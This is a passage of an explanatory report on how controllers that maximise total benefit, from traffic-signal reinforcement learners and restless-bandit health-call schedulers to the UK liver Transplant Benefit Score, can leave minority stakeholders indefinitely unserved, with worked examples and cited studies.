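# How aggregate-efficiency objectives starve minority stakeholders in learned controllers

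## What a learned controller optimises and what starvation means

A learned controller chooses actions using a rule learned from data or simulated experience rather than written by a programmer. Many such controllers divide something scarce, such as road space, radio bandwidth, processor time or visits from health workers. The controller's stakeholders are the people or groups whose welfare depends on the division. Designers usually train these controllers to maximise the total benefit, but the total can be large even if a stakeholder gets nothing for as long as the system runs. Work on this problem draws on welfare economics, machine learning, and the much older engineering of computer networks and operating systems.

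In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Fair Traffic Signal Control*, Raeis and Leon-Garcia (2021) simulated a traffic light where a main road crosses a side road. In their simplest traffic pattern, about three times as many cars arrive on the main road as on the side road. They trained a controller by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error against a numerical score. Every few seconds the controller receives the *state*: how many cars are queuing on each approach, how long those cars have waited in total, and which road has green. It then takes an *action*, which is to give green to one road or the other. Each phase must last at least ten seconds, including three seconds of yellow. The *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

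After each action comes a *reward*, a single number. Training adjusts the policy to raise the *return*, which adds up the present reward and all later ones, with distant rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. When γ is 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away carries about 37 percent of the weight of an immediate one, so the controller can accept a small loss now for a gain later.

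Raeis and Leon-Garcia call the design of the reward the hardest part of the problem. A common choice is minus the number of cars queuing. Each car adds one to the count for every second it stands still, so maximising the return minimises the total waiting time of all the cars (ignoring discounting). A driver in the fifth minute at a red light adds exactly as much to the count as one who pulled up a second ago, so some cars can end up waiting intolerably long.

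### From a list of benefits to one number

Each action gives every stakeholder a separate benefit, and the single reward combines these benefits into one number. Suppose that ten seconds of green on the main road lets eight cars through there and none on the side road, written (8, 0), while green on the side road gives (0, 2). A policy followed over time likewise yields a list of returns, one per stakeholder. Such lists have no natural ranking. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that with a single reward, the best policy is the one with the highest expected return. When the rewards are kept as a list, there is only a Pareto set, meaning all the policies under which nobody can gain without somebody else losing.

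Standard training algorithms maximise a single number, so the designer has to supply a welfare function, a formula that combines the stakeholders' benefits into one figure. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a theorem from social choice theory that gives conditions under which such a formula exists. The theorem covers any consistent ranking of three or more outcomes that always places an outcome higher if it is better for everyone, orders any two outcomes only by how the stakeholders fare in those two, and stays stable when the measurements shift slightly. Some continuous function of the stakeholders' individual costs will reproduce any such ranking. The theorem doesn't determine which function to use, since sums and formulas based only on the worst-off both meet its conditions. Hall and colleagues judge that, in practice, industry norms and conventions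 largely settle the choice.

Learned controllers are conventionally trained to maximise the sum of everyone's reward, which *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes as "a common choice". In this report, *summed objective* means any such target, which welfare economists call utilitarian. An average over a fixed set of stakeholders is equivalent. Summing is well established in traffic research. *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (Zhang, Nassir and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 recent papers on learned control of several intersections at once. Most of the rewards measured vehicles, through quantities such as queue length, delay or throughput, and queue length alone was the most common choice. Only two of the 44 papers included pedestrians in the reward. Leaving pedestrians out is a separate failing from summing,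 because a pedestrian whose wait is not included in the reward has no weight under any welfare function.

Adding has real attractions. It is simple, and it has a convenient property that most other formulas lack: the order of addition doesn't matter. Summing each stakeholder's benefits over time and then across stakeholders gives the same total as summing across stakeholders at each step and then over time. In symbols, with rᵢ(t) for stakeholder i's benefit at step t:

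Σᵢ Σₜ rᵢ(t) = Σₜ Σᵢ rᵢ(t)

The designer can therefore combine the list into one number at every step and use any standard algorithm. *FairDICE* (2025) makes this point for any fixed set of weights, and adds that standard methods do not apply once the welfare function is nonlinear, as with a sum of logarithms. Under a nonlinear function, the value of one more unit to a stakeholder depends on how much that stakeholder has already had, and the state may not record that.

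There is also a principled case for a summed objective, which is the right one when the system's purpose is to maximise the total. Hall and colleagues consider solar producers on a shared power line that cannot carry all of their output. Cutting as little energy in total as possible maximises renewable generation, a goal that some laws set.

Maximising a plain sum becomes a problem when it also matters who gets what. The survey *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Reuel and Ma, 2024) describes three requirements that researchers have placed on a fair welfare function. Efficiency requires that an outcome that is better for everyone scores higher. Impartiality requires that the score stays the same when stakeholders swap places. Equity requires that the score rises when some benefit moves from a better-off stakeholder to a worse-off one and the total stays the same. A plain sum meets the first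 two but fails the third, because such a transfer doesn't change the sum.

Siddique and colleagues trained agents to harvest four crops on a ten-by-ten simulated grid, with the total harvest as the reward. The agent trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, scored 700 in total. Almost all of that came from one crop, and the worst-served crop contributed 0.01. When the researchers adjusted the same agent's choices after training, its total rose to 804, so the original agent had not found the highest total. They also trained three agents directly on a welfare function that favours the worst-off, and two of them still left one crop at or near zero. I think this neglect was partly a failure of search, not only a consequence of the objective.

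### Starvation

In an operating system, many programs want the processor, and a scheduling rule picks which one runs next. *Scheduling 2*, a lecture from Berkeley's operating-systems course (Kubiatowicz, 2026), defines starvation as a thread (one strand of a running program) failing to make progress for an indefinite period. The University of Auckland's *Starvation* adds the condition that the resource is available, yet the waiting process never receives it. This separates starvation from plain shortage, because free slots on the processor keep coming up but always go to other programs. The definition applies directly to a learned controller, where a stakeholder starves when it needs service and the controller passes it over indefinitely.

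Starvation requires constant competition. Course notes from the University of Illinois Chicago describe a low-priority job that can wait forever because there are always higher-priority jobs. The job may run when the load drops at two in the morning, or it may still be waiting when the machine shuts down.

Optimising an average can starve jobs even without learning. One classic hand-written scheduling rule always runs the job with the least work remaining. Kubiatowicz notes that this rule provably minimises average response time, but that a long job may never run if short ones keep arriving.

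*Bounded waiting* is a guarantee against starvation. The textbook definition, as in Brooklyn College's *The Critical Section Problem*, limits how many times others may go first after a process has made its request. This limits waiting time only if each turn also has a maximum length. Round-robin scheduling has both limits. If N jobs take turns of at most Q milliseconds, no job waits more than (N − 1) × Q milliseconds to run again, so with ten jobs and 20-millisecond turns the longest wait is 180 milliseconds. Bounded waiting rules out starvation. Without it, starvation "may or may not occur", according to DePaul University's *Bounded Waiting*, so a controller that has starved nobody so far may still have no bound.

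Receiving a low share is different from starving. Proportional-share schedulers run low-priority jobs less often, but every job makes progress. A stakeholder who always receives two percent of the processor may have good grounds to object, but is not starving.

A long wait counts as starvation only if it never ends. Teaching notes from the University of Manchester give the example of a printer that serves users in alphabetical order, so Aaron is happy and Zachary waits a long time when the office is busy. Zachary gets his pages once the queue clears, but the same rule would starve him if the colleagues ahead of him never stopped printing.

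Measurements can fail to distinguish a long wait from an endless one. Islam and Li (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control*, describe "systematic starvation of vehicles on low-demand approaches" under earlier learned controllers, even as overall efficiency improves. They simulated 18 intersections in Colorado Springs and recorded the longest continuous period in which the average wait on any approach stayed above 60 seconds. Under a learned controller with no fairness term, that period lasted between 270 and 437 seconds, depending on the share of self-driving vehicles. The 500-second measurement window was too short to show whether such a wait was long or endless. Ordinary traffic signals did worse, with at least one approach above the threshold for the entire window, so the neglect is not unique to learned control.

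Starvation also differs from unequal error rates, which most readers will know from algorithmic fairness. Reuel and Ma observe that most research in that field concerns one-off classification. A typical standard there is equalized odds, which requires a classifier to produce false alarms and misses at the same rates in every group. Suppose a clinic's software detects need equally well in the town and in the hills, but its scheduling controller sends every nurse to the town. The hills are starved of visits even though the error rates are equal. If the software instead missed twice as many cases in the hills but a nurse called on every household once a year, the error rates would be unequal, but every household's wait for a visit would have a limit.

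### Two ways of being a minority

The side road in the traffic example and the long job both count as minorities here, but in different senses. The side road is at a disadvantage because few cars use it, while the long job is at a disadvantage because it takes a lot of processor time to finish, so each unit of benefit uses up more of the scarce resource.

A controller that maximises total efficiency can starve a majority. A phone at the edge of a mobile network's coverage needs more airtime for the same amount of data than a phone beside the mast, so a base station that maximises total data will favour the phones with strong signals. If most phones in the area have weak signals, and the few with strong signals always have something to download, the majority starves. Such a controller can also favour a minority. When one short job is waiting with a hundred long ones, the shortest-remaining-time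 rule runs the short job first.

A group's size matters most when one action serves all its members together. A green light serves everyone on the side road, so more drivers there would increase the total benefit of giving them a green. When a processor runs one job at a time, a long job gains no priority from other long jobs waiting. A small group can also be less efficient to serve. Changing the light delays the main road by a roughly fixed amount, so the delay per side-road car served is small if twenty are waiting and large if there are two.

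In the 1960s Edsger Dijkstra published a method for sharing one resource among many processes that prevented a total standstill but still allowed an individual process to starve. Donald Knuth then found the first method that also prevented starvation. Designers of some Unix systems addressed starvation with aging, which raises a job's priority the longer it waits. Network engineers instead changed the welfare function, using formulas from the families now known as alpha-fairness and max-min fairness. Hall and colleagues include proportional fairness on the Internet and fair scheduling in cellular base stations among the rules already working at scale.

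## Why a summed objective can give some people nothing

Suppose a controller divides one hour of service between two sites. An hour at the first site produces 10 units of benefit, and an hour at the second produces 1. The units might be megabytes delivered to two phones, or patients seen in two villages. If the first site gets a fraction t of the hour and the second gets the rest, the total is

10t + 1 × (1 − t) = 1 + 9t

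The total rises with t, so it is greatest at t = 1. The first site then gets the whole hour and the second gets none, for a total of 10. An even split would produce 5.5.

This happens even when the sites differ only slightly. If the second site produces 9.99 units an hour, the total is 9.99 + 0.01t, which still rises with t, so the second site gets nothing. An even split would produce 9.995, a loss of one part in 2,000. At exactly 10 units an hour every split gives the same total, and at 10.01 the second site gets all the time, so a difference smaller than most measurement errors can decide which site gets the whole hour.

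Mathematicians call this a corner solution. The possible splits of the hour between two sites form a line, and each end gives the whole hour to one site. The total has a constant slope along that line, so it is highest at an end. With three sites, the possible splits form a triangle, and each corner gives the whole hour to one site. When the objective and the limits are all linear, some corner is always among the best allocations. With a single shared limit, such as one hour, each corner serves one site. If the sites also share a tank of fuel, a corner can serve two sites, and each further shared limit adds at most one more. With ten sites and two shared limits, the total is greatest (barring ties) when at least eight sites get nothing.

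Limits on how much time each site can use spread the service a little further. If no site can use more than 20 minutes, the best plan gives 20 minutes each to the three sites with the highest yields and none to the others, even a site whose yield is just below the third-highest.

A controller trained by reinforcement learning moves gradually toward giving one site all the time. Suppose the two sites yield 10 and 1, and the controller picks one at random each minute, choosing the first with probability p. Its expected total is 1 + 9p. A common training method adjusts p through an underlying parameter, which changes on average in proportion to 9p(1 − p). This change is positive until p reaches 1, so training keeps taking time away from the second site. When the yields are 10 and 9.99, the average change is 900 times smaller and random noise can outweigh it, so the trained controller may split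 the time or give it all to the site with the lower yield.

Many training algorithms also add a bonus for randomness to keep the controller trying things, so the second site may get some turns as a by-product of the training settings. With the usual form of bonus at a weight of 1, it would get about one turn in 8,100 when the yields are 10 and 1, and nearly half the turns when they are 10 and 9.99. Lowering the weight moves both cases closer to giving the first site every turn.

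### One setting for everyone

Some controllers must choose one setting for everybody instead of dividing a resource among them. Suppose a clinic holds one session a week, in the morning or the evening. Ninety-five patients gain 1 unit each from a morning session and nothing from an evening one. Five shift workers gain 10 units each from an evening session and nothing from a morning one. The morning total is 95 and the evening total is 50, so a controller that maximises the sum chooses the morning, and the shift workers gain nothing.

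It makes the same choice the next week because the numbers are the same. If the clinic held evening sessions in a fraction q of the weeks, the average weekly total would be 95 − 45q, which is highest at q = 0. Alternating between morning and evening sessions would lower the average to 72.5. After a year of morning sessions, each morning patient has 52 units and each shift worker has none, but the totals for the following week are still 95 for a morning session and 50 for an evening one.

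The second site in the earlier example lost out because an hour there produced less. The shift workers lose out even though each of them gains ten times as much from a session as a morning patient does. Each would have to gain more than 19 units for the evening total to be higher, or more than 190 if there were 950 morning patients. Under a plain sum, enough small gains elsewhere will always outweigh the needs of a small group, however large those needs are.

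Giving the shift workers one evening session every twenty weeks would lower the average total by only 2.4 percent, from 95 to 92.75. But even that small reduction counts against a controller trained on the sum. In standard reinforcement learning theory, there is always an optimal policy that takes the same action whenever the state is the same, so taking turns never raises the total unless something in the state changes between turns.

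### When a sum leaves nobody out

Both examples assume that the last unit of service is worth as much as the first, which is often untrue. A nurse's first visit to a village may find the urgent cases, while the tenth finds mostly people who are well. Suppose that the benefit at each site grows with the square root of its time, so that the total is 10√t + √(1 − t). The best split is the one at which an extra moment is worth the same at both sites:

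10 / (2√t) = 1 / (2√(1 − t))

This gives t = 100/101. The second site gets 1/101 of an hour, or about 36 seconds, which is a small share but not starvation.

At the best split, an extra minute is worth the same at every site that gets any time. A site gets nothing if even its first minute would be worth less than that. This can happen even when returns diminish. If the first site's yield falls steadily from 10 units an hour at the start to 5 at the end, a second site that yields 1 unit an hour still gets no time. The square root avoids this because its slope is infinite at zero, so a small enough amount of service is worth more at an unserved site than at one already being served.

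The service also has to be divisible. The clinic can't hold part of a session in the morning and part in the evening, but it can divide the year. Suppose a shift worker's first visit of the year is worth 30 units and later ones are worth 10. The first evening session then has a total of 150, which beats 95, so the sum is greatest with one evening session a year. (The controller must know whether that session has already taken place.)

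So maximizing a sum leaves nobody with nothing when the benefit is divisible and its returns diminish steeply enough. Whether these conditions hold depends on the service and the people, so a designer has to check them in each case. A designer can also impose diminishing returns by summing the square roots or logarithms of the benefits, which is how alpha-fairness changes the result for the two sites.

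### Is the fault in what is summed?

A utilitarian can accept this arithmetic and reply that the examples add up megabytes and clinic visits when they should add up welfare. A nurse's next visit probably does more good in a village that has had none for a year than in a town that had nine this month, and a sum of welfare would include that difference. The philosopher R. M. Hare defended utilitarianism along these lines. He argued that adding up welfare gives equal weight to everybody's equal interests, and that maximising the total tends to spread out money and goods because they usually matter more to people who have little.

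The economist Amartya Sen answered this defence in his 1979 Stanford lecture *Equality of What?*. Diminishing returns lead to equal shares only if everyone turns resources into welfare equally well. Sen imagines a disabled person who gets half as much welfare from any given income as someone who takes great pleasure in every dollar. The total is greatest when the last dollar adds the same welfare for both, which means giving more money to the person who enjoys it more. The disabled person then receives less money, in addition to getting less welfare from any given income.

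To see the size of the effect, suppose one person's welfare is the square root of their income, the disabled person's is half the square root of theirs, and they have a total income of 100 to share.

| Division of income | Welfare of the other person | Welfare of the disabled person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 each | 7.07 | 3.54 | 10.61 |
| 80 to the other person, 20 to the disabled person | 8.94 | 2.24 | 11.18 |

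Total welfare is greatest when income is split 80–20. Compared with equal incomes, this split raises total welfare by about 5 percent and increases the ratio between the two people's welfare from two to four. If the welfare curve is less steep near zero, maximizing the sum can leave the disabled person with no income.

Sen's example already assumes that welfare is measured perfectly, so better measurement does not answer it. A utilitarian can then either accept the result, arguing that moving money to the disabled person would take more welfare from the other person than it gave, or reply that in real cases the sum often favours the disabled person. Someone who cannot walk, for example, may get far more from the first thousand pounds spent on a wheelchair than anyone else would get from the same money. The second reply is right about wheelchairs, but it protects disabled people only when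 they would gain more from the money than others would.

The protection sometimes fails in health care. Some institutions add up quality-adjusted life-years, which count a year for less if the patient is in pain or can't manage daily tasks. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues point out in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that this gives disabled people lower priority. The same operation adds fewer adjusted years to a disabled person's life, just as the same income adds less welfare in Sen's example.

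### How the UK liver score works

Both explanations, the wrong target and the sum itself, can be tested on the UK's system for allocating donated livers. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body responsible for organ donation, introduced it in March 2018. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* lists two expected results, both of them totals: more life-years gained from transplanted livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list.

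Until then, livers went to transplant centres by geographic zone, and each centre chose among its own patients by need. The new scheme ranks patients nationally by a Transplant Benefit Score. Statisticians fitted two survival models to the records of past patients, and a hand-written rule sorts current patients by the result. Unlike a reinforcement learner, the system does not learn by trial and error or plan for future livers.

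The score applies mainly to livers from brain-dead donors. Some go first to super-urgent patients and other patients in higher tiers. When a liver reaches the ordinary adult list, the computer combines 21 facts about each patient, such as age and type of disease, with 7 about the donor. One model predicts how long the patient would survive on the waiting list without a transplant, and another predicts how long the patient would survive with this liver.

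Each prediction takes the form of a survival curve, which gives the chance of still being alive at each future date. As NHS Blood and Transplant defines it, the score is the difference between the areas under the two curves over five years:

score = ∫ [S₁(t) − S₀(t)] dt, from t = 0 to t = 5 years

Here S₁(t) is the chance of being alive at time t with the transplant, and S₀(t) is the chance without it. The area under a survival curve up to five years is the average number of days such a patient would live in that time. The score is therefore a predicted gain in days, with a maximum of about 1,826. The patient with the highest score gets the offer. If that patient's doctors decline, the offer goes to the patient with the next-highest score.

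The designers reserved a share of livers for patients with "variant syndromes", who may need a transplant because of something like unbearable itching. Relieving an itch would add little to a score measured in days of survival, so a lottery sends these patients about a tenth of the livers that reach this stage. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, which covers the period to September 2025, reports that 491 of 4,910 livers went down this route.

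### Why the five-year cap works against younger patients

Both curves stop at five years. Suppose a 30-year-old would live 3 years without a transplant and 38 years with one, and a 65-year-old would live 1 year without one and 13 years with one. The younger patient gains 35 years and the older one gains 12. But within the five-year window, the younger patient gains 2 years and the older one gains 4, so the older patient ranks first.

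In this example both patients outlive the window if they get the liver, so only their survival without it affects the ranking. Narayanan and colleagues find that the real score behaves similarly. About 85 percent of patients survive five years after a transplant, so predicted survival with a liver is close to four and a half years for most groups. The score therefore mostly measures how soon a patient would die without a transplant, even though the scheme was supposed to improve on the old one mainly by also considering survival afterwards.

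The cap's developers chose five years because five-year data were readily available and longer follow-up data were not. In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group objected that the cap understated what younger patients would gain.

Researchers modelled the effect in a 2024 study in *The Lancet Healthy Longevity*, starting with 2,093 people with chronic liver disease whom the Edinburgh transplant unit had assessed since 2002. Of these, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to qualify for the UK waiting list. The researchers filled in the remaining inputs with representative synthetic data, calculated scores, and compared patients aged 60 or over with those aged 25 to 49.

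| Median | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease (UK scale) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant, days | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted survival with a transplant, days | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two groups were equally ill by the standard UK measure, calculated from blood tests, but the older group's median score was nearly twice as high. Almost all of the difference came from predicted survival without a transplant. The groups' scores overlapped little, with three-quarters of the younger patients below 1,095 and three-quarters of the older ones above 1,116. Some older patients could reach a score likely to bring an offer with a severity below 49, which is too low to qualify for the list, while many younger patients needed a severity above 60. The American and Eurotransplant systems did not rank patients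 by age.

These are modelled scores for patients from one unit, not a record of who received livers. The researchers also warned that short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data might make the predictions inaccurate. Narayanan and colleagues accept that younger patients are more likely to survive five years without a transplant. If so, the prediction is broadly right and the cap causes the harm.

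Waiting times did change in the direction that the scores imply. BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported in 2023 that patients aged 26 to 39 had waited an average of 172 days before the scheme, about 40 days longer than patients over 60. The gap had since grown to 156 days. (It is the gap that roughly quadrupled, not the wait.)

### Patients with cancer

The score disadvantaged patients with liver cancer for a different reason. The developers had built separate models for patients with and without cancer, using different sources of data. The models predicted that a patient with cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than an otherwise identical patient without it, and a longer predicted survival without a transplant lowers the score. In the scheme's first three years, excluding a suspension during the pandemic, patients with cancer rarely received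 livers through the score, although they made up 18 to 20 percent of the adults joining the ordinary list (147 to 195 people a year).

Nobody could see the error by reading either model alone; as Narayanan and colleagues explain, it appeared only when researchers ran simulated patients through both. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023) used the case to argue for transparency. NHS Blood and Transplant had already updated the score's estimates in October 2022 to correct the bias against cancer patients, but a group of patient charities was still asking in April 2025 whether the correction had worked.

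The low priority may have had some medical justification. A reader commenting on the essay by Narayanan and colleagues cites a published reply by Raj and colleagues, who argued that young people with cancer tend to have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. That could justify a lower place in the queue, but not a model in which adding cancer to a patient's record lengthens predicted survival.

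### Fewer deaths, longer waits

A serious defence of the scheme is that fewer people died waiting. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, compared the scheme's first two years with the period before. Deaths on the waiting list fell significantly, patients survived longer after joining it, and survival after transplantation did not worsen. According to the 2024 modelling study, death rates on the list also evened out across age groups once livers moved from younger to older patients, so by that measure the scheme made the system more equal.

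Allen and colleagues, who helped to design and run the scheme, compared results from before and after it began. Sharing moved from regional to national at the same time, so the score may not account for all of the improvement. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the improvement came from national sharing, a better assessment of need, or both. The improvement is also less clear in later figures. In the years before the scheme, 10 to 11 percent of adults died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. In the periods since, the figure has ranged from 6 to 12 percent, so at least one period was no better than before, though the pandemic disrupted transplants in some of those years.

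Supporters can also argue that a younger patient is better able to wait. Someone with 861 days of predicted survival can take a later liver, while someone with 263 days may not live long enough to get one. This is a good argument if the later liver arrives, but a ranking by score doesn't guarantee that, because new patients with higher scores keep joining the list. The transplant surgeon Nigel Heaton told BBC News that younger patients deteriorate while they wait, which jeopardises the eventual operation, and that some die before it.

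Younger patients as a group continued to receive livers, though after longer waits, so they did not starve in the sense used here. Some received livers from donors whose hearts had stopped, which stayed outside the scheme and went to patients chosen by each transplant centre. These livers made up about a quarter of the transplants from deceased donors in the scheme's first seven and a half years. Individual patients could fare much worse than the group. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority however ill they were. Cancer patients came closer to starvation in the first three years, at least for livers allocated by score.

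### The target and the sum

The liver score partly supports the utilitarian's reply. The scheme was meant to maximise life-years, which a five-year cap measures poorly, and the cancer error was a mistake in prediction. Correcting both would help the younger patients and the cancer patients without abandoning the summed objective.

Removing the cap would create another problem. In the example above, the 30-year-old gains 35 years and the 65-year-old gains 12, so an uncapped sum would put the younger patient first even though the older one would be dead within a year or so. Older patients would then be in the position of Sen's disabled person, because they gain fewer years from the same liver. If enough younger patients kept joining the list, an older patient might never reach the top. Krishna Menon, president of the British Transplantation Society, told BBC News that any adjustment in favour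 of one group "will inevitably disadvantage another group". The harm therefore came from both the measured target, which determined who ranked lowest, and the maximising of a total, which put no limit on how long they could stay there.

Some doctors raise an objection that neither correction would address. Heaton and Trivedi point out that younger patients were often born with liver disease or developed it as children, while older patients' illness more often results from drinking or other habits. A sum of days leaves this out unless somebody adds a weight for it, and Narayanan and colleagues doubt that any committee would want to decide how heavily to penalise drinking. They argue that automation favours utilitarian rules partly because such rules are easier to calculate. They do not oppose these rules altogether, but they want the public to choose them democratically.

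The same essay lists three ways to reduce the age bias. The health service could collect data over a longer period, constrain the ranking so that recipients' ages match an agreed pattern, or stop using age. The essay ranks the last option lowest, because removing a sensitive input often fails to remove the bias and can make it worse. In this case, the target would still cover only five years, and other inputs that vary with age could still lower younger patients' scores.

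### The 2025 review

In 2025 NHS Blood and Transplant reviewed whether to keep or change the scheme. In April seven patient organisations submitted a joint statement, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). They accepted that fewer people were dying on the waiting list, but reported that some patients were waiting so long, and in such poor health, that they had thought of suicide. They asked the reviewers to reconsider how much age counts, give more weight to years gained beyond the cap, and include quality of life.

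The review committee's draft recommendations went a long way towards these requests, judging by the response that the charity PSC Support published in September. The charity represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease of the bile ducts usually diagnosed in a patient's twenties or thirties. According to PSC Support's *NLOS*, the draft proposed that:

- the revised scheme should not use age as an unadjusted variable;
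- a simpler score should measure need, including quality of life and clinical factors beyond the existing severity scale;
- patients with cancer or variant syndromes should join a single system, with standard extra points for certain diagnoses;
- patients should be able to appeal against their priority, and a calculator should let people work out their scores.

The second proposal is the largest departure from the original scheme, because it ranks patients by how badly off they are instead of by how much they would gain. It would not rule out starvation by itself, because a patient whose condition is miserable but stable could still wait indefinitely behind a stream of sicker people. The extra points and the right of appeal would have to protect that patient. Quality of life is also difficult to measure, and according to the draft, validated tools for doing so were lacking.

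Adoption has been slow. An updated liver policy took effect on 3 October 2025, but the changes NHS Blood and Transplant (2025) listed concerned the number of livers accepted at one time and the criteria for splitting a liver between patients. In November, *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (NHS Blood and Transplant, 2025) reported that statisticians were still working out the likely effect of the review's recommendations. Around the end of the year, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the committee had finished and that Lisa Mumford and Ian Rowe would lead implementation. Rowe co-authored the 2023 paper on the score's implausible output. PSC Support had already warned about delay at this stage, because adjustments agreed under the existing scheme had gone unimplemented for more than five years.

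## How neglect becomes permanent

The clinic that held a morning session every week did so because nothing about its patients changed between weeks. In practice, neglect usually changes people's condition or behavior. A patient nobody visits may get sicker, and a user whom a service fails may stop using it. Such changes can lower their ranking under a summed objective, so a small initial disadvantage can grow into starvation.

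Planning ahead does not by itself prevent permanent neglect. A *myopic* controller chooses the action with the highest immediate reward, as if the discount factor γ were 0. A *far-sighted* controller also counts later rewards, but if it maximises their total across all parties, it helps a neglected party only when doing so raises that total.

### Decay

Suppose a nurse can make one visit per round. A visit to A gains 10 and a visit to B gains 9, but B's gain shrinks by 10 percent in each round that the nurse goes elsewhere. The nurse starts with A. After ten rounds, a visit to B would gain only about a third of what it would have gained at the start:

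9 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 3.1

At first, B's gain was only slightly lower than A's, and the nurse would have visited B if A's gain had fallen to 8. After ten rounds, the nurse would still visit A even if A's gain halved.

Planning ahead doesn't help B here. Even if one visit restored B's gain to 9, visiting A would still add 10 in every round, so the total is greatest when the nurse never visits B.

Far-sighted planning does help B if B's full gain is 10.5 and B misses a single visit because of a flood. B's gain drops to 9.45, below A's 10, so a myopic controller sends every later visit to A. A far-sighted controller loses 0.55 in one round by visiting B, which restores B's full gain. It then gains an extra 0.5 in each later round by continuing to visit B, so it is ahead after two more rounds, but A now gets nothing.

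Researchers model problems of this kind as *restless bandits*. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits, and each machine (or patient) is called an arm. In the ordinary version, an arm changes only when the controller plays it, but in the restless version, which the statistician Peter Whittle introduced in 1988, every arm keeps changing whether or not it is played. The controller can play only a few arms at a time. Finding the best plan is intractable when there are many arms, so most systems use a shortcut that Whittle proposed.

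The *Whittle index* is defined using a hypothetical subsidy that the controller earns for every day it doesn't call a particular patient. The index is the smallest subsidy that makes not calling as good as calling, once all later effects are counted. The controller calculates the index for every patient and calls those with the highest values. The method requires that raising the subsidy never makes a call more attractive. *Whittle Index Policy for Three State Collapsing Bandits* (2026) describes the rule as a heuristic that is optimal under asymptotic conditions, which roughly means with very many patients. It also cites field trials in which restless-bandit scheduling of health calls proved effective.

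A rule that plans ahead can still neglect someone. In a small example, a health worker can call one of two tuberculosis patients each day and knows whether each has taken that day's tablets.

| Patient | Today's tablets | Chance of taking tomorrow's without a call | Chance with a call | Whittle index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Missed | 30% | 70% | 0.80 |
| First | Taken | 80% | 90% | 0.125 |
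| Second | Missed | 5% | 10% | 0.10 |
| Second | Taken | 55% | 58% | 0.06 |

When the first patient has missed a dose, a call raises the chance of taking tomorrow's by 0.4. Taking tomorrow's dose raises the chance of taking the next one by 0.5, the one after by 0.25, and so on. The call therefore adds

0.4 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 0.8

days of treatment. The first patient's index is always higher than the second's, whatever either of them did today, so the first patient gets every call. In the long run the first patient takes the tablets on seven days in eight, and the second on one day in ten. No other plan produces more days of treatment in total.

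The second patient would not be permanently neglected if calls worked better. For example, if a call after a missed dose raised the chance from 5 to 40 percent, the index would be 0.7, and the second patient would get calls on days when the first had taken the tablets.

### How often the index starves people

In larger simulations, starvation is common. In *Efficient Resource Allocation with Fairness Constraints in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, Li and Varakantham (2022) simulated 100 beneficiaries over 1,000 rounds, with ten served in each round. Under the Whittle index, about half of the beneficiaries never got a turn, while 30 percent got more than 50 turns. Equal sharing would have given everyone 100. Since the remaining 20 percent got at most 50 turns each, the most-served 30 percent must have averaged about 300.

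*Towards Soft Fairness in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022), by the same researchers, reports a similar result in a shorter simulation of 100 rounds and calls the lopsided allocation "an optimal decision" for the objective. It attributes the starvation partly to decay. Beneficiaries who never talk to a health worker slip into a bad state, where a visit does little, so the index keeps ranking them too low to be chosen.

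An earlier study suggests that decay makes starvation more common but is not necessary for it. Prins, Mate and colleagues, in *Incorporating Healthcare Motivated Constraints in Restless Bandit Based Resource Allocation*, simulated 500 tuberculosis patients over 180 days, with 25 calls a day. In one set of simulations, a call was worth making only if the patient's chance of taking the medication had fallen low enough. Patients whose chance fell while nobody called them therefore moved up the ranking, the opposite of decay. Even so, about 76 percent of patients never got a call.

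The neglected patients' priority index stopped rising before it was high enough to get them a call. While nobody calls a patient, the controller's estimate of the chance that the patient is taking the tablets drifts towards a fixed value, which is 10 percent for the second patient in the table. The index then stops changing, and if enough other patients' indices stay above it, the patient is never called.

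Prins and colleagues also simulated patients who benefited most from calls when they were already likely to be taking their tablets. Patients who started missing tablets therefore dropped in priority, as in the nurse example. On average, 474 of the 500 never got a call, while 24 got one every day. The two simulated sets of patients differed in other ways too, so decay may not explain the whole difference.

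Some patients don't need calls, so a patient who never gets one is not necessarily starving. When Prins and colleagues used data from a real treatment programme in India, about 457 of 500 simulated patients never got a call under the index. But 74 percent of the programme's patients took their medication at least nine days in ten anyway. The 76 percent figure is more worrying because adherence among those simulated patients varied widely, and about 61 of the 500 took their tablets on no more than 18 of the 180 days.

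Herlihy, Prins and colleagues (2021), in *Planning to Fairly Allocate*, pointed out that the leading index-based methods either ignored fairness among arms or encouraged it without guaranteeing it. Since the index already accounts for future effects, several researchers have added minimum-service rules to it, including Sharma and Meshram (2026), in *Outcome-Fair Restless Multi-Armed Bandits for Stochastic Deadline Scheduling*.

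### Departure

A badly served person may also leave. The best-known analysis of this is by Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. Their opening example is a speech recogniser that makes more errors with minority accents. Some speakers with those accents give up on it and stop supplying data, so the next version, trained on the remaining users, may be even worse for them. The researchers track the size of each group from one round of training to the next:

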